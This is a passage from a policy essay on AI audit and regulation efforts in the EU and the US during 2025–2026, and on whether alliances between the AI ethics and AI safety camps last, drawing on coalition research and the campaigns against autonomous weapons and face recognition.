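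This difference affects which risks outside evaluators test for. The first draft asked for independent assessment where appropriate. Under the final code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. A developer that never identifies discrimination as a systemic risk doesn't need to hire anyone to look for it.

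The safety camp therefore did better on both the list and the use of outsiders, though industry may have contributed as much to this as the safety camp did, because companies had their own reason to want fewer mandatory tests. The outcome still wasn't everything a safety reformer would want, since the second exception could become important while qualified evaluators are scarce.

The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard, because following it doesn't give a company the presumption of compliance. It is also voluntary, though the duties it covers are mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

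Officials are still working out what parts of the code mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines the commitment to make particular people responsible for systemic risk. A developer must assign four jobs: oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. If the risk is that someone will steal a model, the board might oversee it, the head of security might own it, a risk specialist might monitor it, and internal auditors might check that the others are doing their jobs. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An ethics reformer could use the same structure for discrimination if the developer has put discrimination on its list of risks.

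### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years.

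In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus package that the high-risk duties begin only when standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case they never were (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). This would have given companies that wanted more time a reason to slow the committee down. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed already suspected large technology companies of slowing it down.

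Parliament and national governments settled on fixed dates instead. In June, Parliament backed the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). National governments approved them later that month, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was signed on 8 July and took effect on 27 July.

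| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments were only partly a retreat. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, points out that the EU didn't withdraw any duty already in force and added two prohibited practices. But someone rejected by biased software in early 2027 won't have the protection they would have had under the original timetable.

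The EU has more time but still lacks most of the standards. When Parliament's researchers updated their timeline in late October, only EN 18286 had been published. It covers how a company organises its quality management, while the detailed rules on risk and bias belong to standards that were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. If the missing standards aren't ready by December 2027, companies will have to interpret the requirements themselves, and biometrics companies will need a notified body.

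Opponents of the changes had different reasons. Before the Commission published its proposal, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, signed a letter against the wider package, which they saw as an attack on digital rights, including data protection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU gained time with changes that were mostly cosmetic. The 57 votes against and 174 abstentions may include people who held either view, so they don't measure support for stricter rules.

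It is unclear whether any group devoted mainly to catastrophic risk joined the campaign against delay. Such groups had less at stake, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for hiring software and medical devices but not those for frontier models. The frontier-model duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as originally scheduled.

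## The American audit laws of 2025 and 2026 and who backed them

After the AI Act passed, the EU's rules gave the two camps little reason to keep working together, but American state legislatures have given them more. In 2026, California, Illinois and Virginia all passed laws on independent AI auditors. Groups from both camps supported California's law, though the best-known organisations in each camp aren't among its listed supporters. Only the Illinois law requires companies to be audited, and that audit is about catastrophic risk.

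### A certificate that blocked lawsuits

California's Senate Bill 813 originally offered companies protection from lawsuits in return for accepting private inspection. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025. Its sponsor was Fathom, an outside group that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Under the March 2025 version, a private organisation would send the state's attorney general a plan for inspecting AI products. If the attorney general approved, the organisation could certify models and applications whose developers took "heightened care". A developer sued over an injury or property damage could defend itself by showing that its product was certified at the time. The defence would fail only in cases of intentional misconduct.

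The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family can't recover damages from the company or the software's developer, because neither meant to kill anyone.

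The staff thought the bill would weaken companies' incentives to be careful. A company with a certificate would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and might prefer not to know about them, since knowing could make a later accident look intentional. Certifiers would compete for customers and could attract them by lowering their standards. They would also audit their own independence from the industry. Fathom told the staff that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

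The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies on behalf of injured people, opposed the bill. They argued that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so a meaningful certificate would help a careful company without any new defence, and that a certificate based on poor standards shouldn't protect anyone. The lawyers had a financial interest in the outcome, but their argument is sound.

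Three public-interest groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity (which works on technology's effects on workers and tenants), made a similar objection in a joint letter. They listed bias, discrimination, scams and voter manipulation among the risks of AI, along with catastrophic risks. Their example was a certified armed drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane.

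Discrimination was only a small part of the dispute. A certifier's plan had to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or leave the developer's control, but it didn't have to cover bias. The new defence applied to physical injury and property damage, so it would rarely have affected a lawsuit by a rejected job applicant.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. The committee approved the amended bill, but another committee shelved it in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was looking for legislators in other states to introduce voluntary certification, which would give companies some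 legal immunity.

### The coalition of 2026

McNerney revived the bill in a different form in January 2026. A new state commission would take over the attorney general's role. The bill's official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no longer mentioned a presumption in developers' favour. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

By July, the commission's main job was to write standards for auditors. Auditors would use a "minimum compliance standard" to test whether a system met California law and an "advanced safety standard" to test whether it went well beyond that. The state would designate the most capable auditors as IVOs to apply the advanced standard. For example, an auditor might check that hiring software complied with employment law, and an IVO might then check how well it treated people with rare disabilities whom the law's usual tests miss.

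At a hearing that month, McNerney accepted an amendment on lawsuits over harm from AI systems. The amendment made a system's audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury could hear about the audit and still find the developer negligent.

The list of supporters had also changed a great deal since 2025. The right-hand column below comes from *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing.

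| Position | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Fathom; 21 individuals | Fathom; Alliance for Secure AI; Children Now; Eticas; Little Hoover Commission; Meridian Governance; Mothers Against Media Addiction; Oakland Privacy; Omidyar Network; Transparency Coalition; four academics |
| Support if amended | None | Encode; Secure AI Project |
| Oppose unless amended | None | California Chamber of Commerce |
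| Oppose | TechNet; Chamber of Progress; California Chamber of Commerce; Consumer Attorneys of California; TechEquity Action; Children's Advocacy Institute; California Initiative for Technology & Democracy | TechNet; Valley Industry and Commerce Association |

Eticas audits algorithms for bias, and Oakland Privacy campaigns against surveillance, so both belong to the ethics camp. The Alliance for Secure AI, Encode and the Secure AI Project are closer to the safety camp. Two other supporters, Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction, focus mainly on children, a cause that appeals to people in both camps.

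The supporters wanted the bill for different reasons, as Sunstein would expect. The Alliance for Secure AI wrote that nobody had reliable standards for who should test advanced AI. Omidyar Network, which funds work on technology and society, wanted independent experts to check safety, privacy, security and accuracy. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, mentioned bias and misinformation. Some supporters, such as Eticas, also had a commercial interest, since a market for audits would bring them work.

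The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that weakening the protection from lawsuits created this coalition. The Assembly committee's analysis both proposed the clause on lawsuits and listed the bill's supporters, so most of them had presumably signed up before McNerney accepted the clause. The presumption had disappeared from the bill six months earlier, along with much else. None of the supporters' letters that the committee quoted mentions lawsuits. Fathom had also had a year to recruit allies, and the new commission reserved seats for civil society and workers, either of which could have drawn support.

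The public-interest groups that had objected to the legal protection in 2025 (the Consumer Attorneys and the three groups that wrote the joint letter) appear as neither supporters nor opponents in July 2026. Removing the protection may have ended their opposition.

The ethics organisations missing from the list include the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society. The missing safety organisations include METR, Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. No trade union registered a position, despite the seat for workers, and neither did OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of these organisations may not lobby in California, and an evaluator such as METR may not want to campaign for a law that could bring it business. Their absence doesn't show that they disliked the bill, but without them SB 813 isn't evidence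 of an alliance between the leading groups on each side.

The list also doesn't show that the supporters worked together, because each could have written to the committee without speaking to the others. The clearest sign of influence across the camps is a request from Encode, a safety group, for the legislature to choose some of the commissioners so that the governor wouldn't control the whole body. McNerney agreed to let the Assembly's speaker choose the member for civil society and a Senate committee choose the member for workers, the two seats that mattered most to ethics campaigners.

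The trade groups opposed SB 813, but their earlier criticism of AI auditing had supported the case for it. In a letter against a related bill, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and credentials. The Assembly committee thought this was probably the main reason audit requirements kept failing in California, and SB 813 was meant to fix it. TechNet then objected that California's standards would add to a patchwork, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar ideas. The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. That was a reasonable concern, and the committee suggested specialist working groups.

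### The law that California passed

The legislature kept the working groups but dropped the commission before the final votes on 30 August. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, the Senate agreed without opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

Under the final law, an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, has until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating IVOs. It must consult working groups about standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least a year after its designation. The final law has no commission, so the seats for workers and civil society are gone, as is the concession that Encode had won. Groups from both camps can still seek places in the working groups, but so can the companies. The official summary of the final law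 doesn't mention lawsuits, so it doesn't show what happened to the July clause.

Newsom signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, on the same day. The law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, which supported both bills, says nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering.

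That rule could help customers avoid incompetent auditors, but depending on who counts as an auditor, it might also affect people who investigate companies uninvited, such as Buolamwini and Gebru. The July version of SB 813 defined an auditor as someone who conducts an audit "on behalf of a third party". If the registry uses the same definition, a journalist or academic who tests a product independently wouldn't have to register.

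Neither law orders any company to undergo an audit. California will have official auditors, but other laws will have to give them work.

### Audits without settled standards in Illinois

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires audits before anyone has settled how to do them. It applies to developers of large general-purpose models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models, and manage the dangers of using models internally. Every year, they must hire a third party to check whether they are complying with the law.

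Suppose a developer commits in its framework to have biologists test each new model before release and a named executive review the results. The auditor could read the test records, interview the executive, and find that one model went out before the biologists had finished. The auditor would then have to report the lapse and the company's explanation, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit methods and disclose conflicts of interest in the report. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the report, while the public gets a summary.

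This avoids two weaknesses of New York City's hiring law. Revenue determines which developers need an audit, so a company can't exempt itself by describing its use of AI differently. And someone in government can read more than the company chooses to publish.

However, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and AI has few of these. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about the main risks. California's working groups could eventually supply some of the standards that Illinois needs. Until then, an auditor hired by the developer will have a lot of freedom to decide how closely to look.

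Virginia's House Bill 797 is much more modest. According to the Transparency Coalition, it directs a legislative commission on technology to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

### What happened to audits of everyday decisions

The ethics camp's main hope for mandatory audits in California was Assembly Bill 1018. It would cover automated systems that make or help make "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as employment, housing and health care. Developers would have to hire independent auditors, give them the information they need, and publish a free summary of their findings. New York's law instead makes the employer responsible for the audit, though the employer may know little about how the software works. On 1 July 2026, more than a year after its introduction, AB 1018 was still waiting for a vote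 on the Senate floor.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further on discrimination than any other state law at the time. It required companies that used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to complete impact assessments, but it didn't require outside audits. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

In 2025, California legislators removed audit clauses from bills about both kinds of harm, although the contrast with Illinois suggests that audit requirements for frontier AI are easier to enact. An earlier version of Senate Bill 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers, required an annual audit of whether a company was following its own safety protocol, with the results going to the attorney general. Legislators cut that clause before passing the bill. They also cut audits from a law on companion chatbots, a bill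 on bias in health-care AI, and a bill on chatbots for children that Newsom later vetoed.

The frontier audit requirement returned a year later in Illinois, probably because it affected few companies and some of them wanted it. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, SB 315. AB 1018 would apply to far more businesses, including many that sell only one piece of software for hiring or for screening tenants. A small vendor would find an audit much harder to afford than Anthropic would. The public also paid more attention to frontier models in 2026, although the legislature passed SB 315 in May, before news of the Hugging Face hack.

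Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, has worked on bills for both kinds of audit. She wrote AB 1018 and AB 1405 and chaired the committee that amended SB 813. If California passes a law requiring audits of everyday decisions, the state will already have a registry of auditors to do them. The ethics camp would then benefit from an effort that safety groups supported.

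### Two bills in Congress

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in the House of Representatives. The draft would require large frontier developers to have a federally licensed IVO audit them twice a year. It would also shield IVOs from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that it would protect whistleblowers as well.

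On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its requirements, which depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.
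- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, would also need an IVO to assess continuously whether their precautions are good enough.

The IVO's assessment is much more ambitious than the compliance audit. A company could pass the audit by perfectly following a weak framework, but the IVO is supposed to judge whether the framework works. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares this kind of verification to an independent crash test.

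The bill treats precautions as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. One natural way to apply this is to multiply probabilities by sizes. Suppose a model will produce benefits worth $2 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, so the model passes. If the chance is really 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 billion and the model fails. The IVO therefore has to tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance without any past disasters to estimate from. Many people in AI safety would also object that the company's customers get most of the benefits while everyone shares the risk.

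The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer hadn't carried it out. This would make it safer for an auditor to report bad news, the opposite of the incentive that California's staff feared in 2025.

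An IVO that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. This power partly answers the abolitionists' complaint that audits can't stop anything. But the government would need to justify each order, so the burden of proof would stay with the government, where the ControlAI adviser thinks it shouldn't be.

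The leading developers disagree about that power. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse releases that fail high safety standards. OpenAI wanted the government's role to be advisory. In September, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

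Fathom also backs the bill, as does Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises it for licensing assessors instead of writing technical standards into law. But the bill's official summary doesn't include the June draft's whistleblower protection, which could matter a great deal to auditors who depend on what employees tell them.

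The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). AI legislation generally moved slowly. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### The White House accord

While Congress was considering mandatory audits, the White House got companies to promise voluntary ones. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls work, an external auditor to check them independently, and a board committee to make sure any problems get fixed.

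The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, yet receive no findings for years.

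Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duties, so it is weaker than Illinois law, which requires an auditor to report specified information to the state. The accord's main value may be practical. If six rich companies all hire auditors within a few months, more people will learn to do the work, and legislators will find it harder to accept the claim that the profession doesn't exist.

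Civil-rights and safety groups aren't parties to the accord, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set the standards and best practices themselves.

### Whether any of this covers discrimination

The table compares the audits that each measure requires or prepares for.

| Measure | Position in 2026 | Does anyone have to undergo an audit? | Does it cover discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
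| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | No | It could, depending on the standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yes, the largest frontier developers | No, its subject is catastrophic risk |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | No, it orders a study | Undecided |
| California AB 1018 | Awaiting a Senate vote in July | Yes, developers of systems for important decisions | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Sent to House committees in July | Yes, large frontier developers | No |
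| White House accord | Voluntary | The six companies have promised to | No, it names cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes discrimination. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If thousands of employers used the same model and it wrongly rejected 100,000 disabled applicants, the harm would come from many separate decisions and involve no deaths or property damage. An IVO that noticed the problem would have no duty under the Act to assess it.

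The narrow definition can be defended on much the same grounds as the EU code's short list of mandatory risks, since other laws already cover those employers. But an IVO must submit a plan for assessing catastrophic risk to get a federal licence, so if federal work dominates the market, few auditors will learn to measure bias in frontier models.

California's system is the main exception. Its IVOs must show expertise in assessing "the risks posed by an AI system or model", a phrase broad enough to include a biased lending model. The working groups will probably decide how much of this breadth to keep, so even ethics groups that took no part in the campaign for SB 813 have a strong reason to join them.

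### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed so little on AI that both camps have relied on the states. Both would therefore be set back by pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The idea returned in the Great American AI Act draft. According to ML Strategies, a consultancy, the draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model.

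A wide range of groups opposed the draft. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates joined a revolt against it, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling federal pre-emption a "non-starter".

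These opponents didn't need a joint organisation or a shared view of AI. A union might have wanted to keep state rules on software that manages workers, a safety group might have wanted stronger federal rules, and Roy might have been defending states' powers. Opposing a bill is easier than agreeing on a replacement, because the opponents don't have to decide which harms auditors should examine.

Obernolte and Trahan made the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption much narrower. It would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk from frontier models. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children, and regulate the companies and people who use AI. The official summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of state law the clause targets.

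The change gives the two camps different interests. An ethics group could see the June draft as a threat to state rules on biased software, but most of those rules would survive the July bill. Safety groups would give up their main state victories in exchange for federal audits and emergency orders. Some may accept, because the federal IVOs would have a broader job than the auditors in Illinois and a way to get a dangerous model suspended. But they would depend on a Commerce Department that reports to the president. State attorneys general could choose to receive audit reports and enforce the Act's reporting and verification rules. If a future administration licensed weak auditors, though, the states couldn't require stronger ones.

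## Do reformist alliances outlast alliances for bans?

The evidence doesn't suggest that alliances for audits last longer than alliances for bans. The longest-running effort to draw in people from both AI ethics and AI safety began as a campaign to ban autonomous weapons. Reformers have won more laws and frameworks than campaigners for bans, and most of these are still in force, but few of the groups that supported them have visibly kept working together.

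### What coalition research predicts

In 1999, trade unions, environmentalists and many other groups protested against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) studied these groups' attempts to cooperate, including some that failed. They distinguish "event coalitions", built around a single protest, from enduring coalitions, whose members keep cooperating afterwards. They found that common interests and a shared way of describing the problem were necessary but not sufficient. Each group also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and had to convince the others that it would keep its promises and help settle disputes.

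Signing an open letter takes a minute and commits nobody to spend money or attend a meeting, so thousands of people can sign one without having any reason to speak to each other afterward.

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews research on why some coalitions last. Threats bring groups together, but this effect can fade. An American antiwar coalition fell apart after the Democrats won the White House, because many members had seen Republican leadership as the problem. Money and staff also help coalitions last. A network of unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin lasted ten years, then collapsed as the unions' support declined and old disagreements resurfaced. Coalitions also depend heavily on "bridge builders", people with ties to several of the groups.

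Alliances don't always need shared beliefs. In the late 19th century, three American organisations campaigned for unadulterated food. The Farmers' Alliance feared big business in the East, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food made people want alcohol, and the National Consumers' League thought women should protect their households. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu, whose study Van Dyke and Amos discuss, concluded that this variety of reasons helped broaden the coalition.

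However, Van Dyke and Amos think this works best in loose alliances. Groups that meet often and plan together need to agree on more. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) cites related research in which coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology. That is a problem for audits, because writing a standard takes years of meetings. The meetings may build trust, but they also give the two camps many more chances to discover disagreements.

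Another body of research comes from the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s. As Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, explain, it sorts beliefs into three layers:

- **Deep core beliefs** are basic values, such as how much weight to give future generations.
- **Policy core beliefs** concern a whole policy area, such as which harms from AI are the most serious.
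- **Secondary beliefs** concern narrower matters, such as how often an auditor should visit.

An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. The advocacy coalition framework predicts that they will give up secondary beliefs before core ones, and that when core beliefs are in dispute, the line-up of allies and opponents will stay fairly stable for about a decade. Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed evidence, with some members staying loyal and others defecting.

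If this theory is right, an alliance for audits has a weak basis. Its members agree that outsiders should check AI companies, but not on which harms matter most. Sunstein thought people could cooperate for a long time without settling that kind of question, while Sabatier's framework suggests that they will gradually return to allies who share their priorities.

But the framework doesn't imply that alliances for bans generally last longer either. Two groups can share the core belief that no machine should decide to kill a person, whatever else they disagree about, but people who want to prohibit superintelligence share no such belief about it with people who consider it a fantasy. How long an alliance lasts may therefore depend more on what its members believe about a particular technology than on whether they want to audit or ban it.

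The framework also gives reformists some reason for optimism, because it predicts that opponents learn from each other most readily when the conflict is moderate, the subject has accepted quantitative data, and they meet in a prestigious forum with professional norms. A good standards committee could meet all three conditions. It might even counteract the "devil shift", the framework's term for the tendency to exaggerate opponents' power and malice. However, the evidence for learning across coalitions is also mixed.

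### Four tests

This research suggests four questions to ask about any alliance between the camps:

1. Do the same groups still act together?
2. Have they kept doing so after a defeat, a change of government or a loss of public attention?
3. Is what they won still in force?
4. Does it still serve both camps?

Only the answers about groups and defeats show whether an alliance has lasted, because its achievements can remain in place after it breaks up. The US Voting Rights Act, for example, remained law long after the coalition that won it had split.

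### The campaign against killer robots

Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it in London the following April. The campaign sought a ban. At the launch, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch (2013) said that robots able to target and kill without human intervention "should never be built".

People worried about advanced AI soon took up the cause. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) announced a letter that the Future of Life Institute had helped organise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about loss of control, presented it with Toby Walsh, another AI researcher. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people signed it. Two years later, according to Conn (2017), founders and chief executives of nearly 100 companies in 26 countries signed another letter, warning that autonomous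 weapons would allow wars "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend".

The companies turned out to be unreliable allies. Conn lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those calling for the ban. In February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote Google's announcement of new AI principles, which no longer included the company's promise not to build AI for weapons. Dropping that promise didn't amount to opposing a treaty, but it removed one of the few commitments that would have required a signatory to give something up.

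The campaign groups have been much steadier. Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until 2021 and still sits on its steering committee. The committee had 11 members in 2018 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Steering Committee members*, 2018) and now has 12 (Stop Killer Robots, *About Us*). The wider membership grew from more than 270 organisations in May 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2025) to more than 300.

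Several members of Stop Killer Robots also work on the concerns of the AI ethics camp. Privacy International, which investigates surveillance, and Amnesty International both sit on its steering committee. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties is also a member, and Kris Shrishak, who is based there, spent years working on AI standards. An organisation can evidently campaign for a weapons treaty while trying to improve technical standards.

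No organisation devoted mainly to catastrophic risk sits on the steering committee. The Future of Life Institute has instead worked alongside the campaign. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Ministers and UN officials at the forum called for treaty negotiations to start at a conference in Geneva in November (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin*, 2026).

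Human rights groups made the same request. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". An Amnesty programme director, quoted in Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026), said the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat".

Both sets of campaigners lost. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating binding rules, and midway through the conference Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour, as reported in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the 128 countries in the weapons convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The countries agreed only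 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

The campaign called this a "watered-down mandate" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In the same article Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that countries were content to talk about the weapons "for the 14th year". The campaign and the institute both carried on after a similar conference failed in 2021, and they have now supported a treaty for more than a decade. There is less evidence that they plan their work together, so their cooperation is on a law rather than within an organisation.

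Coalition research helps to explain why this effort has lasted. The two camps fear different things about autonomous weapons. Someone in AI ethics may fear that a weapon will mistake a civilian for a fighter because of the civilian's skin colour or clothes. Someone in AI safety may fear that two armies' systems will escalate a conflict before any person can intervene. The camps do not have to agree on which danger is worse, because keeping a human in control would reduce both. Human Rights Watch (2024) has also drawn on the other camp's authority, citing Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn about catastrophic risk, in support of binding rules.

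The campaign also has paid staff, public and private donors, and people with experience of earlier treaties. Two of its senior staff worked on the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Human Rights Watch chairs the campaign that led to the 1997 ban on landmines. Meanwhile, the threat has grown. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been used to some extent in conflict zones.

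The campaign has also changed its demand and now seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and set rules for the rest. The best example of a durable alliance for a ban has therefore become partly reformist.

It still hasn't won a treaty, and a treaty might not last. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine ban because they feared a Russian attack.

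### Bans on face recognition

Campaigners for city bans on face recognition, by contrast, won quickly but then lost some of what they had won. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using the technology. Other cities followed, including Boston in 2020. Civil liberties groups led the campaigns, using evidence from researchers such as Buolamwini and Gebru.

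The reversals began once crime became a bigger political issue than police reform. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020, then in July 2022 allowed it for investigating violent crimes. Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission, but the legislature granted it a year later. San Francisco and Boston kept their bans through the same period.

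The AI Act's prohibitions have so far held up better than its rules for high-risk systems. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the Digital Omnibus added to them while postponing the high-risk rules. They include bans on scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

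But the law is weaker than the campaigners wanted. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of European digital rights groups, had campaigned since 2020 against biometric mass surveillance. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to ban all live face recognition in public places. National governments wanted exceptions for the police. The final law lets officers use live face recognition to look for certain missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, usually with approval from a court or independent authority.

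Organisations devoted to catastrophic risk had no prominent part in either campaign, so the bans offer some evidence about how long prohibitions last, but little about alliances between the camps. They also undermine the idea that prohibitions are always more fragile than procedures. In Europe, the ban on emotion recognition at work took effect on time, while the audit-like duties for hiring software won't apply until December 2027.

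### The pause letter and the statements that followed

The March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, lists 31,810 signatures. Most of the famous signatories, including Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, came from the technology industry or the safety camp. But Marc Rotenberg, a veteran privacy campaigner who had led EPIC, also signed.

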